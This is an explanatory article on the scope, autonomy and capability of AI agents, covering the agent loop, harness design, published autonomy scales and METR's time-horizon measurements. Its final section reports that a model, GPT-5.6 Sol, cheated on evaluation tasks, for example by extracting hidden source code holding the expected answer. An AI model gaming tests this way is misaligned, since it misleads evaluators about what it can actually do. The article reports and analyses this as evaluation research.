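# Scope and Autonomy of AI Agents: Model Capability, Tools and Built-in Checks

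## What is an AI agent, and what do its scope and autonomy mean?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions towards a goal. A language model on its own only generates text that continues the text it is given. When software lets it run searches, edit files or make payments and feeds the results back to it, the same model can book a journey or repair a program. Two well-known agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, write and change computer code for their users. All the software around the model, including the prompts, tool definitions, memory handling and permissions, is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold.

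Agents vary widely in the range of tasks they do and in how closely people supervise them. A narrow agent does one kind of task, with tools and instructions suited to it. A general-purpose agent does many kinds, usually with broad tools such as a web browser or a shell, a program that runs typed commands.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside one from Anthropic based on the model directing its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition includes independence, which makes it awkward for studying how independent a given agent is. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of agents in use, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition leaves the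 degree of independence open, so it is better suited to comparing agents.

### The agent loop

Suppose a company builds an agent to handle its staff's expense claims. The agent has three tools, one to read receipts, one to look up the expenses policy and one to file claims. An employee uploads a photo of a taxi receipt and asks the agent to claim back the fare.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the pattern that the next steps follow, using OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's message, and sends it to the model. The model generates either a final reply or a request for a tool call, which is a piece of structured text that names a tool and the inputs for it. In the first round, the model requests the receipt reader. The harness runs the tool, adds the output (taxi, €42, 3 March)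 to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt to the model. In the second round, the model requests the policy on taxis, which allows up to €50 a ride. In the third, it therefore requests a claim for €42, and the accounting system returns a claim number. In the fourth, it generates an ordinary message telling the employee that the claim has been filed. The loop stops because that message contains no tool call.

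The three calls form a tool chain because the later ones depend on what the earlier ones returned. This chain is very short, as Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

The model never accesses the accounting system directly. It generates a request, and the harness determines whether and how to carry it out. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) strictly separates the model's proposals from executed actions because one output may lead to several actions or none.

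The model also carries nothing over from one round to the next, so its only record of earlier steps is what the harness puts into the prompt. Codex resends the conversation with every request, which makes the prompt keep growing. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there.

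Zhang and colleagues also put the loop into symbols. At step $t$ the outside world supplies a raw signal $x_t$ (the photo), and the harness holds a running memory $\mu_t$. Then

$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the tidied-up observation, $g$ the goal, $c_t$ the prompt that the harness builds from the goal and all the observations so far, and $y_t$ the output of the model $M$. The sign $\sim$ means that the output is a random draw, so the same prompt can produce different requests. This is one reason why an agent may pass a test one day and fail it the next with nothing changed. The model appears only in the last of the three expressions. The harness computes the first two and handles $y_t$ after the model produces it.

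### Six jobs of the harness

Zhang and colleagues divide a harness into six jobs: Observe, Context, Control, Act, Update and Govern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, uses much the same division under longer names and adds the trade-off that a designer faces in each job.

*Observe* means turning a raw signal into something the model can use. The harness converts a photo of the receipt into a merchant, a date and a total. If it passes on only the total, the model can't detect that a restaurant bill included two bottles of wine. Passing on every printed character would mix the useful lines with loyalty-scheme adverts and opening hours.

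*Context* is the choice of what goes into the prompt, such as the page about taxis instead of the whole policy handbook. Summaries and extracts take little compute, but they can leave out a clause that matters.

*Control* covers what happens next. If the policy lookup fails, the harness might try twice more and then ask the employee. Guo and colleagues describe a trade-off between looser loops, which handle surprises better but drift more easily, and tightly scripted ones, which are steadier but can prevent a sensible departure from the script.

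*Act* turns a text request into an operation, such as entering €42 in the accounts. *Update* saves information that later steps need, such as the claim number. Without that number, a retry could file the same taxi ride twice.

*Govern* is the enforcement of permissions, budgets and checks. The harness might reject any claim whose total differs from the total on the receipt, and hold any claim above €200 until a manager has looked at it. Rules like these are built-in checks, the parts of the agent system that test, limit or stop its work. Guo and colleagues argue that the runtime should enforce such constraints wherever possible, rather than relying on the model to follow its prompt. The model will follow an instruction like "Never file a claim above €200" most of the time, perhaps nearly always, but a filing tool that rejects such claims doesn't depend on what the model generates.

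Codex has a sandbox that controls which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. But Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

### Scope, autonomy and capability

An agent's scope is the range of tasks, tools and settings in which the people responsible for it intend and allow it to work. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Capability is how well a system performs when tested, regardless of how much freedom it has in use.

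An agent's capability, scope and autonomy can vary separately, although the agents that make the news tend to have a lot of all three. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It may run all day in the background of an application, doing sums that nobody supervises, so it has a narrow scope but a lot of autonomy. Another agent may have many tools and still stop to ask its user for guidance. According to the paper, capability doesn't determine autonomy either, since developers can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a much weaker one run alone if its task is simple and well defined. The paper therefore treats autonomy as a design decision. To show this, it takes one imaginary agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request, and describes five ways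 of running it. These form one of several published scales of autonomy.

Organisations already distinguish between what employees can do alone and what they may do without approval, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil observe in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). In their procedure for the company's agents, reviewers first assess what an agent is technically able to do. They then decide how much of that ability it may use unsupervised, based on the risk, how reversible its actions are and who answers for mistakes. Zheng and colleagues rated their own data engineering agent as highly capable but deliberately held it to a lower level of autonomy. Singapore's IMDA, the government body responsible for digital industry, likewise lists the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy as separate risk factors.

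Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent's capability should limit its autonomy, so an agent that can't plan shouldn't get a job that requires it to plan alone. Feng and colleagues are willing to leave a weak agent unattended. These positions are compatible because how capable an agent must be before people can sensibly stop watching it depends on how much it has to do. Zheng and colleagues themselves allow a less capable system more freedom within a tightly limited scope.

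### The expense-claims agent in two versions

Instead of building its expense agent with three purpose-made tools, the company could give the same model a shell, a browser and an email account, and let employees ask for whatever they need.

| | Narrow version | General-purpose version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read a receipt; look up the policy; file a claim | Shell, browser, email |
| What it may do | File staff expense claims under the company's policy | Expense claims and related office work, such as chasing a hotel for a missing invoice |
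| What it can do | Those three operations and no others | Almost anything the employee's own account permits, including deleting files and writing to customers |
| Who approves its steps | Nobody for claims up to €200; a manager above that | The employee, before any command that changes something, any online form and any email; reading needs no approval |

The narrow version has the smaller scope and, for most claims, the greater autonomy.

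In the table, "can do" refers to reach, meaning what the tools make possible. How well either version does the work depends on its capability, which we can learn only by testing. A browser makes it possible to fill in the claims form, but the agent may still enter the wrong number in a box.

The narrow version of the agent can do little beyond what it is allowed to do, because its list of tools sets the limit. The general-purpose version can do much more than it is allowed to do. The company never meant it to write to customers, for example, but its email tool will send a message to anyone. Permissions and approvals have to block such actions, which is why Guo and colleagues say that more expressive actions need stronger permission control, sandboxing and auditing.

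Each property can change without changing the others. A stronger model should raise capability without changing what the agent may do or who approves its actions. Giving the narrow version a fourth tool that reads company card statements widens its scope. Turning off approval requests in the general-purpose version increases its autonomy but leaves its scope and model unchanged.

Codex users can make that last change in a settings file. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, one setting determines what Codex can technically do, and another determines when it must ask for approval. Users can set Codex to only read files and never ask, to edit files within one project and ask before going outside it, or to run without a sandbox and never ask, which OpenAI does not recommend. They can also send approval requests to a second AI agent for review. The check remains,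 but no person is involved, so by the definition above, autonomy increases.

The three may still be related in practice, since people presumably give more freedom to systems that work. But capability is not the only factor. Anthropic's researchers found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code lengthened smoothly across model releases. If capability were the only cause, run length should have jumped with each new model.

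### Three explanations, and one score

Suppose the company wants the general-purpose version to handle all of its travel and expenses without anyone approving each step. It could buy a stronger model and change nothing else, hoping the agent will plan better and misread fewer receipts. It could keep the model but add tools and improve the harness, for example by connecting the agent to the card provider, making error messages clearer and keeping a better record of past claims. Or it could add built-in checks, such as the rule about matching totals or a reviewer that reads each claim before it goes in. These are the three main candidates for what makes agents broader in scope and more autonomous.

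Checks are part of the harness, since they belong to Govern, but they deserve separate treatment because they work differently. A new tool adds to what an agent can do, while a check mostly blocks things or sends them back for another attempt. A check can still raise the success rate if the second attempt is better. It can also change what people are willing to let an agent do unattended, even when the success rate hardly changes.

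Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, may not be enough to choose between these explanations. Suppose the narrow version gets 90 of 100 test claims right and the general-purpose version gets 75. Both use the same model, so the model can't explain the gap on its own. The cause might be the purpose-made tools, the shorter prompt, or the filing tool, which rejects mismatched totals and so gives the model another try. Now suppose a rival firm reports 85, with a different model, a different harness and checks it doesn't describe. We can't tell from the three scores which firm has the better model.

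Zhang and colleagues write an agent as $H_h[M_m]$, harness $h$ wrapped around model $m$, and the score measures the two together. A harness with a lot of task-specific support does part of the solving and raises the score. A harness whose interface the model handles badly can hide ability that the model has. A run may end normally with the task unsolved, or earn credit for the task and then end abnormally, so Zhang and colleagues count valid completion separately from success.

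A benchmark score is also a poor guide to an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues criticize benchmarks for focusing on how accurately agents finish tasks by themselves, and argue for measuring autonomy separately. An agent that would do excellent work if it could ask its user one question may score poorly on these benchmarks.

To measure what each part contributes, researchers have to hold one part fixed and change another. Zhang and colleagues ran several models in each of four general-purpose harnesses, with the same tasks, tool permissions and resource budgets, and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. Each harness kept its own prompts and loop, however, so this kind of comparison can show that changing the harness changed the score but not which of the six jobs was responsible.

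## How are levels of scope and autonomy defined?

Researchers have published several scales of autonomy. Most have five or six levels, with more autonomy at the higher numbers, but the scales aren't interchangeable because they define their levels differently. Depending on the scale, a level describes the person's role, the AI's role, how much work goes on without oversight, or how much of the program the model controls. There are fewer scales for scope, which most research calls "generality".

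### Four scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role. In their running example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents.

1. *Operator.* The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
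2. *Collaborator.* The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any time, for instance if the agent starts inventing references.
3. *Consultant.* The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge, such as which literature to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. *Approver.* The agent contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or consent to a consequential step. It picks a format for the report and asks for a yes or no.
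5. *Observer.* The agent does everything. The user can read its activity logs and has an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed test environments and for work so complex that a user's corrections would make it worse.

The user in this scheme is whoever made the initial request, which may be another AI agent. An agent that only carries out another agent's orders would be at level 1 even if no person were involved, although the two agents together could be highly autonomous.

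*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines levels of autonomy by the role of the AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) At level 0 there is no AI. The AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant at level 2, a collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads the work at level 4, and a fully autonomous agent at level 5. The consultant helps only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues' scale instead uses "consultant" for the user, at a level where the agent does most of the work.

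Morris and colleagues also predict how capable a system must be for each level of autonomy to be likely to work in practice. They grade capability by comparison with people, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent", "expert" and "exceptional" (at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults) to "superhuman". They expect AI to work as a consultant if it is either an expert narrow system or an emerging general one. The narrow system needs a higher grade because a general system may be much better at some tasks than its overall grade suggests. They predict that Level 5 will probably need an exceptional or superhuman general system.

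Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted their scale from the one that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. It runs from A.0 to A.5, according to how much an agent can do without direction from its "principal", the person or people it works for:

- A.0: it can act only as the principal dictates.
- A.1: it does a single automated task.
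- A.2: it does a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control at any time.
- A.3: it does most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions.
- A.4: it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them.
- A.5: it does everything without oversight.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on three other dimensions too. Efficacy (E) combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity (GC) ranges from a single direct goal to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order. Generality (G) is the breadth of tasks at which it succeeds. They graded four systems in this way:

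| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy grade, though AlphaGo can only play Go. The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four but less generality than either language model. The grades are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but they show that generality and autonomy need not rise together.

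Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, called a multi-step agent, it also determines what happens next and whether the loop continues. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Users and developers give up more control at each higher level, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that this increases the risks to people.

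### Grading the expense-claims agent

The narrow version of the expense-claims agent files claims of up to €200 by itself, while the general-purpose version needs the employee's approval for anything except reading. The definitions suggest roughly these grades:

| Scale | Narrow version | General-purpose version |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Plans like level 4, needs approvals like level 1 |
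| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.4 | A.2 or A.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 2 | Level 2 or 3 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fourth of five | Fifth of five, if we ignore approvals |

Feng and colleagues define their levels by who plans the work and how often the agent needs a person. The general-purpose version doesn't fit neatly into any level, because it plans for itself but must ask before every change. The narrow version probably ranks higher, because they describe an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy.

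The narrow version also ranks higher on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where "all tasks in certain circumstances" describes its €200 limit almost exactly. AlphaGo got A.3 with only one task, which suggests that the grade depends on how much of its own job a system does alone. A literal reader could still give the narrow version A.1, since filing claims is a single automated task.

Both versions look like consultants on Morris and colleagues' scale because they wait for a request. The general-purpose version might count as a collaborator because it goes back and forth with a person over approvals, so more contact with a person can mean a higher level on this scale.

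Mitchell and colleagues' scale ranks the two versions in the opposite order. The model in the narrow version can only choose among three functions that developers wrote, while the other version can use a shell to write and run its own code. The approvals complicate this ranking, because Mitchell and colleagues call systems that retain some human control "semi-autonomous". Their top level seems to depend on what a model could initiate, which is closer to an agent's reach than to its independence.

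Levels on different autonomy scales can't be matched by number. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and included only those with at least "intermediate" autonomy. It treated Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to level 2 on the user-role scale.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a four-level scale that may suit mixed designs better. According to Lassiter and Bent, the levels from lowest to highest are only recommending an action, acting after a person approves, acting unless a person stops it, and acting with no human involvement. We can apply these levels to individual actions. The narrow version files a €42 claim at the highest level and a €300 claim at the second. The general-purpose version reads files at the highest level and sends emails at the second. This describes both agents accurately, but anyone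 comparing two products gets a list of levels for each instead of a single grade.

### Defining scope: tasks and tools

Scope covers a range of tasks, tools and settings. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks for which a system reaches a target level of performance, so a system's generality depends on the target. Suppose a general-purpose agent can attempt ten kinds of office work, and gets at least 95% of cases right in three of them and at least 60% right in eight. Its generality is three kinds of work if the target is 95%, and eight if the target is 60%.

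Morris and colleagues divide systems into narrow and general, and a general one must also handle metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills. They don't specify which tasks count, and they leave the share a system must pass as an open research question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, argues that existing efforts still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and proposes a list of abilities to include.

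Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate generality on five levels instead of using a two-way split. The levels are a single speciality (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several different domains (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4) and all of them (G.5). The narrow expense agent is G.1. The general-purpose version is probably G.3, like Claude with tools, but the company intends it only for expense claims and related office work, so its scope is much smaller than its generality.

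A product's label may not match its scope or autonomy. Staufer and colleagues classified agents by what they could do in practice, regardless of how their makers advertised them. They counted Claude Code as general-purpose because it can do many kinds of work by writing code, but excluded GitHub Copilot as a narrow coding tool.

The range of an agent's tools can't be graded simply by counting them. Both versions of the expense agent have three tools, yet one can file claims and the other can delete files and write to customers. Mitchell and colleagues more usefully describe what they call versatility by how many subject areas an agent works in, how many types of task it performs, how many forms of input and output it handles (such as text, speech and images), and how well it exchanges information with other programs.

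Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act that tools provide. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) defines five levels of autonomy, adapted from theirs, and five separate levels of agency based on operational reach. The paper treats reversibility as part of agency. An email to a customer is equally hard to take back whether the agent sent it alone or an employee approved it first.

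*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems for chemistry, grades autonomy by whether the evidence a system collects changes what it does next, because the number of tool calls isn't a good guide. ChemAgent is at level 1 because it gets no feedback from outside experiments, although it updates a memory of past tasks to improve its reasoning. LLM-RDF is at level 3 because it turns plans into robotic experiments and interprets the readings.

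### Why a level needs an operating domain

A level 4 self-driving car drives without help from a driver, but only under specific conditions, such as certain streets or weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The level means very little without them, since a shuttle on one private road and a taxi in a busy city could both be level 4.

*Molecular LLM Agents* argues that a claim about an agent's autonomy is meaningful only relative to a stated domain, and that a description of that domain should cover the supported tasks, tools, environments, instruments, resources and safety constraints.

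*Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on systems that check an AI model's reasoning, sets a stricter condition. It requires developers to declare the domain in advance, as a test they can apply to an input before the system starts work. "Polynomial equations of degree 4 or less with real coefficients" qualifies because anyone can check whether an equation fits before trying to solve it. A description written afterwards to fit the successful cases does not qualify.

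For the narrow expense agent, the company could declare the domain as "a single receipt in euros, for a category listed in the policy, with a total of up to €200". Software can check all of that before the agent sees the claim. "Claims that the agent can handle" would be useless, as nobody could tell in advance which claims those are. The domain of the general-purpose version is much harder to define, since "related office work" has no clear limits. A level assigned to a broad agent may therefore mean less than the same level assigned to a narrow one.

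The domain has to reflect what is legitimate as well as what is feasible. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could easily move through a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it at certain hours by hospital policy. If the robot enters during those hours, its makers' guarantees no longer apply, however well it navigates. For the expense agent, an equivalent might be a claim from a colleague who is under investigation for fraud, which the agent should leave alone even if the receipt is easy to process.

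More testing inside a domain doesn't extend the domain. If the expense agent processes another thousand taxi receipts correctly, the company can be more confident in how it handles taxi receipts, but learns almost nothing about how it would handle hotel bills in dollars.

### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy should be treated as a design decision, and they support this with five scenarios in which only the user's role changes. Codex's approval settings let users choose the level of autonomy in a real product.

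The weakness of the scenarios is that the imaginary agent does well at every level. At level 2, the user can step in when an agent loops endlessly on a search or invents references. At level 5, nobody corrects it, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that simple errors can then compound over many steps. A developer can set a weak agent to level 5, but the result may not be useful.

Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to become available as capability grows. They write that capability "unlocks" ways of working without determining them, and that people may prefer less autonomy, for example when they want to learn a skill. Feng and colleagues present Morris and colleagues' account as a rival view in which greater capability leads to higher levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, instead treats Morris and colleagues'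 autonomy levels as a dimension separate from performance and generality.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) offers some evidence for the unlocking claim. It studied agents that sent emails, ran shell commands and managed files without step-by-step direction, and judged that they appeared to be at level 2 on Mirsky's scale of 0 to 5. Level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person, which these agents could not do reliably. Morris and colleagues had predicted this kind of obstacle, writing that their higher levels may work well only if a system is good at judging when to ask for help.

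Morris and colleagues' pairing of autonomy levels with capability looks too strict for simple work. They list only exceptional or superhuman general systems as likely to unlock full autonomy, yet they also describe fully self-driving cars as narrow AI. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent runs all day without supervision and needs very little capability. The capability needed for full autonomy therefore depends heavily on the operating domain.

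Both views can be true if they describe different kinds of autonomy. Granted autonomy is the freedom that people give an agent through its settings, approval rules and instructions. Sustainable autonomy is how much freedom the agent can use before its results become unacceptable to those people. A developer can change granted autonomy in a minute without changing the model. Sustainable autonomy depends on the model's capability, the difficulty of the task and how serious a mistake would be.

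Zheng and colleagues draw a similar line in their procedure at ExxonMobil, which has five levels of capability and five of permitted autonomy. An agent that can plan and call tools to complete tasks set by people is at the third capability level, so it can have at most the third level of autonomy. At that level, a person must approve each action unless it is reversible or the company can limit the damage in some other way. This rule could justify both versions of the expense agent. The narrow version can file small claims alone because the company can recover a mistaken €42 payment, while the general-purpose version has to ask before emailing a customer because the company can't recall the email.

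To evaluate an agent's autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose starting with as little user help as possible and adding more until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. A stronger model should need less help and so receive a higher level, even if the finished product still asks its user just as many questions. Their evaluation therefore measures something close to sustainable autonomy, while their five scenarios describe the autonomy a developer grants.

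### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels in autonomy certificates, which would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) and its environment. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue the certificates.

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a set of evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, the structured arguments engineers write to show that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for revisions. If the developer changed the tools or the environment, the certificate would lapse until it was renewed. For example, connecting the narrow expense agent to card statements would require a new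 review, though Feng and colleagues would allow a faster one for minor changes.

They see several uses for certificates. Evaluators could focus on long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and on how well agents consult their users at the lower levels. Developers who combine agents could predict which ones will work together. For example, a group of only level 1 agents would all wait for instructions.

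Feng and colleagues also want safety frameworks to assess more than whether an agent succeeds alone. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails alone but succeeds once its user clicks "approve". A test without users would make the level 4 agent look safer, although the two pose similar risks. Certificates are limited for a related reason: a level 4 agent's restraint depends on the person approving its actions, and Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve without looking.

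Certificates are still a proposal, and issuing them would require tests of how agents behave with their users. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks instead, but they don't give a count. Their one example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, is a classification scheme rather than an evaluation, though it does illustrate their concern because most of its levels describe what a system *can* do without help. Time horizons also measure capability, in terms of the length of task a model can complete. Feng and colleagues consider inspecting an agent's code a useful first step, but it doesn't reveal how the agent and its user interact.

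## How are scope and autonomy measured?

Researchers measure autonomy mainly by reading an agent's code, testing how long a task it can complete, and studying records of how people use it. These methods can produce different results for the same agent because the code contains the limits a developer set, tests measure what the agent can do under good conditions, and usage records show how much freedom people gave it. To measure scope, researchers mostly count the fields in which people use agents or compare success rates between fields.

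### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, scored agents by reading their settings instead of running them. This costs little and avoids the risk that an agent does damage during the test. They chose applications built with AutoGen, popular open-source software in which developers set, for example, whether an agent may run code and when it must consult a person.

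Three researchers read the code of ten applications and agreed on scores for five attributes, each with three levels. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, determine how much impact the agent can have, while the other three determine how well people can oversee it. The scores are below, with the number of applications at each level in brackets.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy |
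|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power (1) | A container, walled off from the host computer (2) | Internet and host computer (7) |
| Orchestration (order of steps) | Fixed in advance (2) | Flexible, but with a set end (5) | No set end (3) |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
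| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Most of these applications could run any code without asking anyone, but some scored high on one attribute and low on another. GPT-Academic, for example, got the highest level for actions, environment and orchestration but always consults its user. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that whoever chooses the defaults has a lot of influence over how much autonomy agents have. Composio's developers were an exception and consistently overrode the default that keeps code inside a container.

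Cihon and colleagues measured the initial agreement among the three raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. It was 0.64 overall and 0.67 for orchestration, but only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add tools of their own that AutoGen's settings don't mention. The human-in-the-loop scores are inconsistent. Dream Team and GraphRAG both have one sub-agent that consults a person while the others work alone, but Dream Team got the highest autonomy level on this attribute and GraphRAG got the lowest.

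Two of the five attributes measure reach, so neither version of the expense-claims agent would score higher on every attribute. The general-purpose version would score higher for actions because it has a shell, and the narrow version would score higher for human in the loop because it files small claims on its own. Cihon and colleagues keep the attributes separate, which seems wise because a total would make these two different agents look alike.

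Even with full access to an agent's code, it isn't clear how to score approval requirements. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and say the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how difficult a task an agent can complete alone. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because models were mastering each new benchmark too quickly for anyone to draw a long-term trend. Every task takes a person some time, so human time puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale.

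They collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In the easiest, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One in the middle, a script that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. Among the hardest is an eight-hour job speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. To get these times, METR had skilled people attempt most of the tasks, which took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. For each task it usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It then has the agent try each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time $t$:

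$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

In this curve, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since a task with $t = h$ has a 50% probability of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter, so this model should complete a 10-minute task about 80% of the time. A ratio of five implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86, and with that value the formula gives the model about a 12% chance on an eight-hour task. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that a constant risk of failure per unit of time could explain why success rates fall as tasks get longer.

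The 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements, because both come from a single curve fitted to all the tasks. METR (2026) points out that doing better on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Success on long tasks flattens the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the model still does those just as well.

The first results showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new set, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

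### What a time horizon does and doesn't mean

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon comes largely from which tasks the agent can do, so not every task of that length has an even chance of success. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a task of the kind that GPT-5 always fails wouldn't gain much by running it again.

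The people that METR times are skilled but come to each task with no background, which METR compares to being a new hire or freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. So a task at a model's two-hour horizon might take someone who knows the project well only 7 to 24 minutes.

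The tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that software can score. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though performance on both improved at a similar rate. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

A time horizon, like any benchmark score, depends on both the model and the harness. Before the main test, METR tries out a new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures. It has also compared commercial harnesses with its own.

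ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, for example, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every variation. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

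### One model with three time horizons

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so the results of a handful of runs can change the estimate a lot.

Cheating made the next measurement even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

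| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The largest value is at least 24 times the smallest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

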